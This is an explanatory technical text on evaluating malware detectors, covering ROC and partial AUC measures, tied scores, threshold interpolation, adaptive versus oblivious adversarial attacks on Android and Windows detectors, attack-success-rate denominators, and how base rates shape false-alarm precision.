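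Škvára and colleagues compare several measures that concentrate on the left of the curve. Detection at a fixed FPR is simply the height of the curve at a chosen rate α. Partial AUC is the area from 0 to α, which one can divide by α so that a perfect detector scores 1:

partial AUC = (1/α) ∫₀^α TPR(FPR) dFPR

Dividing the area under the ROC curve (AUC) up to a false-positive rate (FPR) of α by α gives the average detection rate over that range. The weighted AUC divides the detection rate by the FPR before integrating. Since dFPR/FPR = d(ln FPR), this is the area under the curve when the FPR axis is logarithmic.

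An invented case shows how far these measures can disagree. Two detectors score the same 10,000 benign and 1,000 malicious apps:

- Detector A ranks 300 malicious apps above everything else. Then come 20 benign apps, the other 700 malicious apps, and the remaining 9,980 benign apps.
- Detector B ranks 900 malicious apps above everything else. Then come 500 benign apps, the other 100 malicious apps, and the remaining 9,500 benign apps.

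| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 99.86% | 99.50% |
| Detection at 0.1% FPR | 30% | 90% |
| Detection at 1% FPR | 100% | 90% |
| Partial AUC up to 0.1% FPR | 30% | 90% |
| Partial AUC up to 1% FPR | 86% | 90% |
| Area on a logarithmic axis from 0.01%, as a share of the maximum | 77% | 93% |

A has a higher AUC than B but catches only a third as much malware at a false-positive rate (FPR) of 0.1%. A's curve is 60 points lower than B's up to an FPR of 0.2%, which reduces its area by only 0.12 points because the range is so narrow. B's curve is 10 points lower from 0.2% to 5%, which reduces its area by 0.48 points. A is the better choice for an operator who can accept an FPR of 1%, and B is better for one limited to 0.1%. B has the higher partial AUC up to 1%, even though A detects more at 1%, because the partial AUC also includes the stricter settings where A detects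 much less. If the operator's FPR limit is known, the detection rates at that limit give the most direct comparison.

Škvára and colleagues found in their experiments that measures emphasising low false-positive rates were better correlated with what practitioners need. But no measure based on labelled anomalies was informative when the anomalies used to choose a detector differed statistically from those in the test. Similarly, a detector's high partial AUC on unaltered malware is weak evidence that it will detect malware altered to evade it.

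Detection at a fixed FPR has a weakness of its own, which *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021) treats as a form of overfitting. Reading the height of a test curve at 0.1% assumes that the operator already knows which τ gives 0.1% on the test files. In practice the operator sets τ on other files, and the achieved rate may miss the target. The paper therefore proposes a combined score:

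C = TPR − max(achieved FPR − target FPR, 0) / target FPR

A detector with 90% detection and an achieved FPR of 0.11% scores 0.8 if the target FPR was 0.1%, but −9.1 if the target was 0.01%.

### When the lower AUC wins at the reported threshold

*Bytes to Threats* (Eljamal and Hendawi, 2026) compares three detectors that read the raw bytes of Windows programs. MalwareFormer, the paper's own detector, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. AvastNet and MalConv are convolutional networks, which look for local patterns. Each detector reads the first 50,000 bytes of a file. The test set has 17,211 malicious and 13,022 benign files, with no adversarial changes to the malware.

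| Detector | AUC | FPR | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalwareFormer | 99.61% | 1.94% | 98.58% |
| AvastNet | 99.68% | 2.46% | 98.31% |
| MalConv | 99.14% | 3.56% | 95.16% |

AvastNet has the highest AUC, but MalwareFormer misses 46 fewer malicious files and raises 67 fewer false alarms. Eljamal and Hendawi conclude that MalwareFormer offers the better trade-off at the threshold used in practice, but they do not state that threshold.

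The figures for MalwareFormer and AvastNet are enough to compare them only at false-positive rates between 1.94% and 2.46%, where MalwareFormer has the higher detection rate. An ROC curve never falls as the false-positive rate rises, so MalwareFormer detects at least 98.58% at every rate from 1.94% upwards, and AvastNet detects at most 98.31% at every rate up to 2.46%.

One point per curve gives very little information outside that range. AvastNet has the larger AUC, so its detection rate must be higher at some false-positive rates. The difference in AUC could come from a lead averaging about four points over all false-positive rates below 1.94%, which would make AvastNet the better choice at 0.1%. It could equally come from a lead of less than a tenth of a point over all the higher rates, which would matter little in practice. Readers would need the full curves, on a logarithmic axis, to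 tell these cases apart.

The AUC ranking is shaky because the gap between MalwareFormer and AvastNet is only 0.07 points. In a separate experiment on input length, Eljamal and Hendawi report an AUC of 99.17% for MalwareFormer with the same 50,000-byte input, 0.44 points below its AUC in the comparison.

MalwareFormer's false-positive rate varies with entropy, a measure of how random a file's bytes look. Compressed and encrypted files have high entropy, and malware writers often pack their programs this way. In the highest entropy band, MalwareFormer flags 14.24% of benign files and misses only 0.08% of malware, while in the other bands its false-positive rate never exceeds 2.07%. The accuracy in the highest band implies that it contains about 300 benign files, or 2% of the total, which produce roughly 43 of the 253 false alarms. An overall ROC curve averages over the bands, so a company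 whose own software is mostly compressed could see far more false alarms than the curve suggests.

### ADD at three settings

For a defence against attacked malware, the most important threshold sweep plots the detection rate on attacked files on the vertical axis. He et al. report a short sweep for ADD, a plug-in that re-examines files the base detector has labelled benign. They set ADD's threshold to give a TNIR (the share of true negatives that ADD turns into alarms) of 10%, 5% or 1% on the calibration set.

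They call the share of successful attacks that ADD stops the normalised decreased attack success rate, or NDASR:

NDASR = (ASR without ADD − ASR with ADD) / ASR without ADD

He and colleagues divide by the original success rate because the base detectors were not equally easy to fool to begin with.

The attack, AdvDroidZero, rewrites real apps without knowledge of the detector's internals and was limited to ten queries per app. For each base detector, He and colleagues drew 1,000 malicious apps that the detector had caught, attacked them, and then applied ADD to the successful evasions, so the attack did not take ADD into account. The training apps were from 2016 and 2017, the calibration apps from the first part of 2018, and the test apps from the rest of that year.

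Drebin-DL feeds DREBIN's features to a neural network. APIGraph adds information about what Android's functions do, and MaMaDroid uses the pattern of calls between functions.

| Base detector | NDASR at TNIR 10% | NDASR at TNIR 5% | NDASR at TNIR 1% | Achieved TNIR at the 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 97.53% | 94.32% | 80.49% | 1.01% |
| Drebin-DL | 98.55% | 94.77% | 63.66% | 0.38% |
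| APIGraph | 96.41% | 92.40% | 59.70% | 0.29% |
| MaMaDroid | 98.40% | 94.79% | 83.82% | 1.84% |

At the 10% setting, the four results are within about two points of each other, and Drebin-DL is first. At 1%, they are spread over 24 points, with MaMaDroid first and Drebin-DL third. With Drebin-DL, the share of successful attacks that get past ADD rises from about one in 70 at 10% to more than one in three at 1%. A paper that reported only the 10% column would make the choice of base detector look unimportant.

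The change of order looks like a set of crossing curves, but the last column suggests a simpler explanation. He and colleagues set the thresholds on older apps, and on the test apps the nominal 1% came out anywhere between 0.29% and 1.84%. The ranking by NDASR at this setting is exactly the ranking by achieved TNIR. MaMaDroid turned nearly five times as large a share of true negatives into alarms as Drebin-DL did, so it had a much looser threshold. To find out whether the curves really cross, one would have to compare all four at the same achieved rate. (MaMaDroid is also a special case because ADD could not work with its features directly, so He and colleagues used the version of ADD built for Drebin.)

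The same difficulty affects He and colleagues' test of the calibration procedure. For Drebin at the 1% setting, the chosen training round gives an NDASR of 80.49%, against an average of 55.44% over all rounds, and they take this as evidence that the procedure works. But the achieved TNIR was also higher in the chosen round, at 1.01% against an average of 0.30%, so some of the improvement may come from the looser setting.

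ADD picks the best training round separately for each TNIR, so the three columns may also come from different versions of its two networks. Strictly, they are operating points of the whole training and selection procedure rather than points on a single ROC curve.

Dividing by the original success rate can also change a ranking. AdvDroidZero fooled MaMaDroid in 93.50% of attempts and Drebin in 63.77%. At the 1% setting, ADD stops a larger share of these successful attacks on MaMaDroid than on Drebin, but about 15% of all attempts on MaMaDroid still succeed, compared with about 12% on Drebin.

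### Tied scores

So far, each file has had its own score. If many files share one score, no threshold can separate them, and the curve jumps from one point to another with no operating point in between.

*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme case. It tests ways of detecting attacks on AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by running programs and reading files. One of the detectors is also a language model, which reads the record of a session and gives a verdict with a confidence from 0 to 100. King and colleagues convert this into a score, so a malicious verdict with 95% confidence becomes 0.95 and a benign verdict with the same confidence becomes 0.05.

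The test had 731 sessions in which an attack took effect and 1,140 in which none did. King and colleagues report recall (the detection rate) for three maximum false-positive rates.

| FPR ceiling | Threshold (flag scores above it) | Achieved FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.007 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0% | 0.007 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 7.28% | 0.733 |

Under the 5% ceiling, the judge catches about 5 of the 731 attacks, and under the 10% ceiling it catches about 536. To set the threshold for the 5% ceiling, King and colleagues took the 57th-highest score among the 1,140 sessions without an effective attack. That score was 0.95, and none of those sessions scored higher, so at least 57 of them were tied at 0.95. Flagging scores of 0.95 as well as those above it would raise the FPR from zero to at least 5%, and no threshold gives a rate in between.

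The judge's recall of 0.007 "at 5%" is so low because its scores are coarse, and it doesn't show that the judge is useless. XGBoost, a decision-tree model with much finer scores, had a recall of 0.936 under the same ceiling, with an achieved FPR of 4.91%. The coarse scores are still a real defect for anyone who needs an FPR of 1%, because the judge is no use at that setting until it produces finer ones.

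Malware detectors can have the same problem. A random forest that counts the votes of 50 trees has only 51 possible scores, and rounding scores to whole percentages leaves 101. A scanner that answers only yes or no has a single useful operating point. King and colleagues tested one such scanner, a rule-based Cisco product, and it caught 15.9% of the attacks with an FPR of 16.3%. The simplest way to make ties visible is to publish the achieved FPR next to the nominal one, as King and colleagues do for the judge.

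### Reading between the points

Plotting software usually joins neighbouring points with straight lines. Where no scores are tied, these lines are horizontal or vertical and trace the curve's steps. *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics*, a paper on models of where species live, explains that the line is diagonal where a tied group contains both classes. The area under the resulting curve equals the Mann–Whitney statistic, which counts a tied pair as half a correctly ranked pair, so interpolation is legitimate for calculating an AUC.

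For choosing an operating point, it is legitimate only if the operator is willing to decide some cases at random. Suppose two thresholds give the points (f₁, t₁) and (f₂, t₂), and the target FPR f lies between f₁ and f₂. Applying the looser threshold to a randomly chosen share λ of files, where

λ = (f − f₁) / (f₂ − f₁)

gives an average FPR of f and an average detection rate of t₁ + λ(t₂ − t₁). For the language-model judge, a line from (0%, 0.7%) to (7.28%, 73.3%) passes through a recall of about 51% at an FPR of 5%. The operator could get that result by using the lower threshold for 69% of sessions. Without the random choice, the recall under a 5% ceiling is still 0.7%.

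Random verdicts are awkward in security because an attacker whose file is caught can make a trivial change and resubmit it in the hope that it passes. The same objection applies to the ROC convex hull, which joins only the outermost points of a curve with straight lines. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* describes the hull as an estimate of a classifier's best possible performance, but reaching any point on it between two real thresholds requires choosing between them at random.

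Škvára and colleagues recommend interpolating both detection at a fixed FPR and partial AUC, because the measured FPR can take only certain values. With 100,000 benign files and no large ties, those values are 0.001 percentage points apart, so whether to interpolate rarely matters. With 1,000 benign files and a target of 0.05%, it matters a great deal, because the nearest measured values are 0% (no false alarms) and 0.1% (one false alarm). Reporting detection at the stricter setting keeps the measured FPR within the target.

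When a paper gives only a few widely spaced points, readers can safely conclude only that the detection rate between two points on the same curve lies between the rates at those points. A smooth line through ADD's three settings would be a guess, even if all three came from the same networks.

Straight lines between points are wrong on a plot of precision against recall, which some papers publish instead of an ROC curve. Suppose one threshold gives 10 true positives and no false positives, for a precision of 100%, and a looser one gives 20 true positives and 20 false positives, for a precision of 50%. The point halfway between them has 15 true positives and 10 false positives, so its precision is 60%, but a straight line would put it at 75%.

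## Measuring detection under attack

The worked example gave the scores of five attacked apps, but in a real test researchers have to produce the attacked files themselves. They run an attack on each malicious file in the test set, score the results, and compute the detection rate at each τ as they would for unattacked malware. The detection rates therefore depend on the attack as well as on the defence.

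A weak attack produces a high detection curve, so a measured detection rate is only an upper limit on the rate the defence would achieve against the best possible attacker. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call robustness a negative goal because proving it would require showing that no attack works, but researchers can report only the attacks they tried.

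Carlini and colleagues recommend that researchers who try several attacks combine the results file by file. Suppose one attack gets the first two of five malicious files past a detector, and another gets the third and fourth past it. The detection rate is 60% under either attack alone, but an attacker who can use both gets four files through, which lowers it to 20%. For a defence with a single score, researchers can draw the curve for this attacker by giving each file the lowest score any attack reached.

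### One set of attacked files, or a new attack at each threshold

One way to draw the curve is to run the attack once and score the same attacked files at every τ. Rerunning the attack against the detector at each τ takes more compute. Both methods give the same curve if the attack always pushes the score as low as it can, because it then produces the same files at every threshold. The curves can differ if the attack stops as soon as the detector labels the file benign.

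The five malicious apps from the worked example have clean scores of 0.60, 0.75, 0.85, 0.92 and 0.97. A new attacker can make up to five changes to each app, each lowering its score by 0.09, and stops once the score is below τ. With τ at 0.5, the apps end up at 0.42, 0.48, 0.49, 0.47 and 0.52, so four of the five evade detection. The table compares detection of these modified files at other thresholds with detection when the attack is rerun at each threshold.

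| Threshold τ | FPR | Detection rate, files made at τ = 0.5 | Detection rate, attack rerun at each τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 100% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 100% | 80% |

On the fixed files, lowering τ from 0.5 to 0.4 catches all the malware and adds one false alarm. But the attacker stopped changing those apps at just under 0.5 because that was enough to evade detection. If the threshold is 0.4, one more change to each of the first two apps lets them evade it again.

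If an attacker always made all five changes, the files would score 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.47 and 0.52. A single threshold sweep over those scores reproduces the last column exactly, without rerunning the attack.

The fixed files give misleading results only at thresholds below the one attacked, since a file that scores under 0.5 also scores under 0.6. Researchers who can run such an attack only once should therefore run it at the lowest τ they plan to report, and keep the lowest-scoring version of each file that fails to evade detection.

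The previous section compares three ADD settings on the same files, so those results describe attackers who did not respond to a change in ADD's threshold.

### How far past the boundary the attack goes

Some attacks have a setting for this, the safety margin κ. *Android HIV*, a study of attacks that repackage real malware, ran one of its attacks with no margin (κ = 0) and a large one (κ = 100). For a detector with a single malware score, files with no margin overstate how well the defence works at lower thresholds, as in the table above.

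A secondary detector can reverse this bias. A file that goes far past the malware classifier's boundary has often changed a lot, and many secondary detectors pick up large changes. In the PAD experiments on DREBIN, Li and colleagues tested KDE against two attacks that did not account for its secondary detector. At the same threshold, KDE stopped 96.46% of the files from MaxMA, which keeps modifying a file after it evades the classifier, but only 32.09% of those from SMA, which stops once the file evades it.

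A paper that tested KDE only with MaxMA would have reported an excellent defence. HagDe has the opposite weakness because it looks for files close to the boundary, so the right test for it is an attack that leaves a wide margin.

Rounding can also accidentally push a file with a small margin back over the boundary. DREBIN's features are zeros and ones, but many attacks work with fractions and round them at the end. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, measured the effect on an undefended neural network. One attack that aims for the smallest possible change succeeded against 49.45% of the malware with the better of two common rounding methods, and against 100% with their own method. With the common method, the network would have appeared to detect about half of the attacked malware, although it detected none when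 the same attack used the new method.

Margins also matter when developers generate attacked files for adversarial training. In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*, Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) dispute the PAD paper's position and find that training does not always need files that the model misclassifies with high confidence. The benefit depends on the data, the features and the type of classifier.

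### Oblivious and adaptive attacks on PAD

When a defence combines a malware classifier with a secondary detector, an oblivious attack only has to make the classifier label the malware benign, while an adaptive attack must also keep the detector's score at or below τ. Li and colleagues ran both kinds of attack on the same trained models, with τ set to reject 5% of the validation files. The table gives the results for MaxMA on DREBIN's 1,100 malicious test apps. A rejected app appears to count as detected.

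| Defence | No attack | Oblivious MaxMA | Adaptive MaxMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 96.28% | 96.46% | 0.18% |
| DLA | 96.80% | 96.82% | 0% |
| DNN⁺ | 97.02% | 29.64% | 0% |
| ICNN | 96.62% | 96.64% | 0.09% |
| PAD-SMA | 97.64% | 97.64% | 89.09% |

DLA checks for odd patterns inside the network, and DNN⁺ is the network with an extra output class for adversarial files. ICNN is PAD's secondary detector attached to an ordinary network. PAD-SMA is the full defence, in which both the network and the detector are adversarially trained.

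KDE catches 1,061 of the attacked apps when the attacker is oblivious to the defence, but only two when the attacker knows about it. Its threshold, false alarms and performance on clean malware are identical in the two tests, so the whole difference comes from the attacker's knowledge. PAD-SMA falls from 1,074 to 980. The two defences are about level in the oblivious test, so a buyer who saw only those results would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

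This is why Carlini and colleagues consider tests against attackers who don't know the defence to be of very limited use. Two years earlier, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) had asked researchers who propose detection defences to show that an attacker who knows the defence fails to evade it. They also asked for the detection rate at an FPR of 1% or, preferably, a ROC curve. The 2019 paper extends this request to defences that withhold verdicts, where a ROC curve can show how much each rejection threshold reduces performance on clean files.

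Li and colleagues give no such curve for adaptive attacks, only results at the 5% setting. They could not have drawn one by rescoring the same files, because the adaptive attacker targets a particular τ and each setting therefore needs a new attack.

The adaptive results for PAD-SMA also contain a warning sign, because an attack that didn't use the models' internals lowered detection more than any that did. PAD-SMA still detected 88.73% of DREBIN malware under the strongest attack that used the internals. Mimicry, which only makes malware resemble benign apps and queries the models for feedback, lowered detection to 74.27% when it had 30 benign apps to copy from. On the Malscan dataset, the two figures were 83.45% and 53.68%.

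An attacker with full knowledge can do anything a less informed one can, so the more informed attack should do at least as well. When it does worse, Carlini and colleagues advise suspecting the attack before crediting the defence. Bostani and colleagues similarly call it a common mistake to assume that an attack with perfect knowledge is the worst case. Seven other adaptive attacks left PAD-SMA at exactly 97.64% on DREBIN, the same as with no attack, which again suggests that the attacks were not working.

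### The 2025 re-evaluation

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi retested these defences with a new attack designed for binary features. They used the Malscan dataset instead of DREBIN, with DREBIN-style features and 3,104 malicious test apps. They again set τ to reject 5% of the validation files. The attacker had full knowledge of both models, and the attack was in feature space, as in most of the PAD experiments.

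The next table gives the attack success rate at different limits on the number of features changed. A rejected benign file counts as a false alarm in the FPR, just as rejected malware counts as a failed attack in the success rate. AT-MaxMA is an ordinary network adversarially trained on a mixture of attacks, with no secondary detector.

| Defence | FPR | ASR, up to 10 changes | ASR, up to 50 changes | ASR, no limit |
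|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDE | 5.53% | 93.07% | 100% | 100% |
| ICNN | 10.63% | 94.75% | 100% | 100% |
| AT-MaxMA | 9.61% | 23.32% | 65.17% | 96.62% |
| PAD-SMA | 10.43% | 36.34% | 89.79% | 94.56% |

When the attack had no limit on changes, PAD-SMA detected about 5% of the attacked malware. In the original experiments on the same dataset, its detection rate never fell below 83.45% against an attack that used its internals. The retest used retrained models and slightly different test files, but neither difference could plausibly explain such a large drop.

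The older attacks also did much better in the retest. In the PAD paper, PAD-SMA detected 95.90% of Malscan malware under one of them, PGD-ℓ₂, but in the retest that attack succeeded 79.90% of the time. Li and colleagues had run it for 200 steps, while Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran it for 10,000, tuned it to each defence and used their own rounding method. An attack's name alone therefore doesn't identify a curve. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to check whether the success rate rises.

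AT-MaxMA and PAD-SMA have similar false-positive rates here, so their success rates can be roughly compared. AT-MaxMA does better against attackers who make up to 50 changes, and PAD-SMA leads, by two points, only when the number of changes is unlimited. On this evidence, the secondary detector adds little against an attacker who knows about it. Neither paper reran the new attack on DREBIN, so the 89.09% in the earlier table is still the result of one particular attack, not an estimate of how PAD-SMA would do against a better one.

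### Detecting attacked files is nearly as hard as classifying them

Tramèr (2021) proves in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting altered inputs is not much easier than classifying them correctly, although secondary detectors appeal to researchers because detection sounds easier. Given a defence that either rejects or correctly classifies every input changed by up to a distance ε, one can build a classifier that needs no reject option and correctly classifies every input changed by up to ε/2.

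The construction is short. Suppose an attacker has moved an input x to x̂, at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the defence on x̂. If it gives a class, use that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search everything within ε/2 of x̂ for an input that the defence does not reject, and use the class it gives there.

The search must find something, because the original x is within range and the defence accepts it. Whatever the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x, so it lies within ε of x. The defence correctly classifies everything it accepts within that distance, so the answer is right. The search would take far too long to be practical, but it needs no new training data, and Tramèr argues that data, not computing time, seems to limit robust classifiers.

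This gives a way to check a published result without running an attack. Tramèr adds a defence's FPR, its error rate on clean inputs and the share of attacked inputs it misses, then subtracts the total from 100%. The result is the minimum share of inputs that the defence handles correctly under attack. One image defence had reported rates of 20%, 5% and 19% at a distance of 4, which gives a minimum of 56%. That implies a classifier that is correct on at least 56% of inputs under attack at a distance of 2, where the best known classifier reached 10%.

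Tramèr checked 14 published defences and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Most of them had been tested only on fixed attacks. The check needs a false-positive rate and a miss rate at the same threshold, so it works best with a full ROC curve and can't be done from an AUC alone.

All 14 defences were for images. The proof works for any distance, including the number of features changed, but it assumes that the defence withstands changes in every direction. Many malware defences are claimed to withstand only added features, and the search in step 2 could return a vector that lacks some of the original features. For those defences, the check gives grounds for suspicion but not proof.

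### What the attack success rate is a share of

Papers use different denominators for the attack success rate (ASR). *Android HIV* (2018) divides by all the malware in the test set and calls the result the evasion rate. It reports 99% against DREBIN for an attacker who knows the features and the training data and can query the detector, and 60% for one who knows only the features. The evasion rate is 100% minus the detection rate on attacked malware, and it includes malware that the detector would have missed without the attack.

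Most papers divide by the malware that the detector caught before the attack. If the attacker leaves already undetected files alone, the two are linked by

detection rate on attacked malware = clean detection rate × (1 − ASR)

For a detector that misses 6% of clean malware, an evasion rate of 60% corresponds to an ASR of 57%. The difference between the two rates matters more for weak attacks, where an evasion rate of 10% corresponds to an ASR of about 4%.

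How rejected files are counted can make a much bigger difference. When Jafari and Shameli-Sendi ran an oblivious attack on PAD-SMA, about 103 of the 3,104 files got past both models, and the secondary detector rejected the rest. At the same threshold, the ASR is 3.32% if the rejected files count as caught and 100% if they are left out, because only the files that got through remain.

The numerator also needs checking, because an altered app that no longer works is not a successful evasion. Li and colleagues took 100 DREBIN apps, rebuilt them after three attacks and ran them on an emulator with an automatic testing tool. 80 apps passed before the attacks and between 65 and 68 passed afterwards, so the attacks broke roughly one working app in six.

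Comparing two defences is also difficult when they detect different sets of files before the attack. Suppose that, of 1,000 malicious files, defence A initially catches 900 and defence B catches only the 400 most obvious, all of which A also catches. After an attack, A misses 270 of its 900 files (30%) and B misses 40 of its 400 (10%), but A misses only 20 (5%) of the 400 files that both had caught.

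| Measure | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR on the files each defence caught | 270/900 = 30% | 40/400 = 10% |
| ASR on the files both caught | 20/400 = 5% | 40/400 = 10% |
| Detection rate, all attacked malware | 630/1,000 = 63% | 360/1,000 = 36% |

The usual attack success rate (ASR) makes B look three times as robust as A only because nobody attacked the 500 harder files that B had already missed. When the test is restricted to files that both caught, A comes out ahead, as it should. However, the 5% figure badly understates how much the attack hurts A.

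### Nine models and a common malware set

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) used this kind of restriction in a study of Windows malware, *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* They compared nine versions of AdvDA, a detector that turns each program into an image and is retrained monthly to keep up with new malware. One version had no hardening, six were adversarially trained against an attack called PGD, and two against an attack called MalGuise. PGD has full access to the model and changes the numbers in the image directly, while MalGuise rewrites the program itself and has access only to the detector's score.

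They set each model's thresholds at FPRs of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and at each setting attacked only the malware that all nine models detected. This common set ranged from 54 files in September 2024 at 0.5% to 541 in November at 2%. The dataset has 1,337 malicious files for September, so the smallest set is about 4% of that month's malware, and each file in it changes the ASR by nearly two percentage points.

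DART (clean) was the least robust of the models trained on small PGD changes. The average ASR against it under an equally small PGD attack fell from 40% at 0.5% FPR to 27% at 1% and 18% at 2%. PGD does not use the threshold, so one set of attacked files can validly be scored at all three settings. But the common set also grew as the FPR rose, from 623 files over the five test months to 1,345 and then 2,152.

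The fall therefore reflects both the lower threshold and the added files. At least one model had missed each added file at the previous setting, so these files may well be easier to disguise. If so, the ASR on the original 623 files fell more steeply than the averages did. Reporting the ASR on those same files at all three settings would have shown the effect of the threshold alone.

The next table gives averages over the three FPR settings and five months. "Large" changes are four times the size of "small" ones. The detection rate covers all the clean test malware, not just the common set.

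| Model | ASR, small PGD changes | ASR, large PGD changes | ASR, MalGuise | Clean detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDA, no hardening | 100% | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| DART (clean), trained on small changes | 28.6% | 99.9% | 15.0% | 68.4% |
| DART (adv), trained on small changes | 3.2% | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| MalGuise (clean) | 100% | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| MalGuise (adv) | 100% | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

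Training against one attack gave no reliable protection against the other. The models trained on MalGuise files failed completely against PGD, and the models trained on PGD did about as well against MalGuise as the unhardened model. Protection against small PGD changes mostly disappeared when the changes were larger. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* found something similar on Android, where versions of DREBIN hardened with feature-space attacks failed to detect malware altered in the problem space. A curve for one attack is therefore poor evidence about another, even at the same threshold on the same model.

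MalGuise (adv) has the lowest ASR against MalGuise, but it misses 69% of unaltered malware. For the unhardened model's detection rate to fall that low, MalGuise would have to succeed against more than half of the malware the model detects. On the common set, it succeeds against 12.9%. Li, Akil and Bertino therefore recommend MalGuise (clean).

MalGuise (adv) also affects the other eight results, because a file that it misses cannot be in the common set. Li, Akil and Bertino acknowledge that the model with the lowest detection rate largely determines the set, leaving only the most confidently detected malware. Dropping MalGuise (adv) would probably have enlarged the set and changed every other model's ASR.

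This bias seems to affect some detectors more than others. *PhantomCall* (2026) broke down its attack results by each detector's confidence before the attack. With MalGraph at an FPR of 1%, the ASR was 91.3% for malware that had scored at least 0.95, but 81.0% for malware that had scored at least 0.999. With MalConv, it stayed between 97% and 100% throughout. A common set would have made MalGraph look about ten points more robust and left MalConv almost unchanged, which could distort a comparison between the two.

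The common set allows a fair comparison of how often an attack fools each model on the same files. But it leaves out the files that are hardest to detect, so it gives a poor estimate of how much attacked malware would get through. The detection rate over all attacked malware, measured at the same FPR for every model, provides that estimate and also uses the same denominator for every model.

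## From error rates to the number of false alarms

Suppose a detector scans a million apps, 1% of them malicious, at a threshold that gives a detection rate of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 9,000 of the 10,000 malicious apps. It also flags 9,900 of the 990,000 benign apps, so more than half of its alarms are wrong. A stricter threshold might give a detection rate of 80% and an FPR of 0.1%. The detector would then catch 8,000 malicious apps and raise 990 false alarms, and about eight alarms in nine would be right.

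Precision, the share of alarms that are right, depends on the two error rates and on the base rate π, the share of malware among all the files the detector sees. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

P(malware | alarm) = P(malware) × P(alarm | malware) / P(alarm)

P(alarm | malware) is the detection rate. An alarm comes either from a malicious file, with probability π × TPR, or from a benign one, with probability (1 − π) × FPR. Therefore

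precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

With π at 1%, this gives a precision of 47.6% at the looser threshold and 89.0% at the stricter one. On a balanced test set, where π is 50%, the looser threshold would have a precision of 98.9%. A reader relying on that test would expect one alarm in 91 to be false, but with π at 1%, more than half would be.

Dividing true alarms by false ones gives a simpler form:

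true alarms per false alarm = π / (1 − π) × TPR / FPR

Cutting the FPR tenfold multiplies the ratio of true to false alarms by ten, while raising the detection rate from 80% to 100% multiplies it by only 1.25.

HagDe's precision of 93.1% came from a balanced test. If one file in a hundred were adversarial, the same error rates would give a precision of about 12%.

### Axelsson's argument

This reasoning entered computer security through intrusion detection, which looks for break-ins in system logs. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagines a small site with a few dozen users. Each day its computers write a million log records and it has two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. The base rate is then 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

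Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs an FPR of about 0.001% for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If the detection rate drops to 70% at the same FPR, precision falls by only eight percentage points, to about 58%. If the detector judges the log in blocks of ten records, an FPR of 0.1% produces 100 false alarms a day and a precision of about 2%, although that FPR would sound excellent in most malware papers.

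Axelsson concludes that an intrusion detection system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise intrusions. This conclusion rests partly on how people respond to false alarms. Axelsson found no experiments on how many a security officer will tolerate, and instead used studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships. These studies suggest that most operators have stopped trusting an alarm by the time half its warnings are false.

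The exact numbers depend on assumptions that Axelsson calls subjective, including the choice of ten records as the unit. Malware detection is also usually easier than in this example, because malicious apps are much more common than one in 50,000, though how common varies by source.

### How common Android malware is

Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, collected several estimates of the malicious share of Android apps: about 6% from industry telemetry, about 8% from a study of app markets, and 16.3% for the whole AndroZoo collection in 2023. They used 10% for their own dataset and warned against treating that figure as a universal benchmark. They also cite Google's 2017 security report for a range of 6 to 10%. That range is hard to reconcile with the installation rates Google later gave for the same year, which were 0.02% on Google Play and 1.48% elsewhere.

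Part of the disagreement is about what counts as malware. In *Beyond Google Play* (2018), 17% of Google Play apps set off at least one antivirus engine, but only about 2% set off ten or more. At the ten-engine threshold, malware made up over 10% of the apps in 11 of 16 Chinese markets.

The share of malware also depends on whether one counts apps or installations. Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020), in *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, examined records from 12 million phones in 2019 and classed 3.4% of the distinct app files as malware. They consider their estimates conservative because they had antivirus reports for only 13% of the files. Google's *Android Security & Privacy 2018 Year In Review* (2019) counts installations, so a popular harmless app is counted millions of times. By that count, 0.04% of downloads from Google Play and 0.92% of installations from elsewhere were potentially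 harmful.

The next table applies the two thresholds from the million-app example to these populations. It assumes that the error rates stay the same, which is optimistic for such different collections of apps.

| Population | Malicious share | Precision at 90% detection, 1% FPR | Precision at 80% detection, 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroZoo collection, 2023 | 16.3% | 94.6% | 99.4% |
| App files on phones, 2019 | 3.4% | 76.0% | 96.6% |
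| Installations from outside Google Play, 2018 | 0.92% | 45.5% | 88.1% |
| Downloads from Google Play, 2018 | 0.04% | 3.5% | 24.2% |

The 1% in the example is close to Google's figure for apps from outside its store. Inside the store, where Google has already removed most of the malware it can find, three in four alarms would be false even at the stricter threshold.

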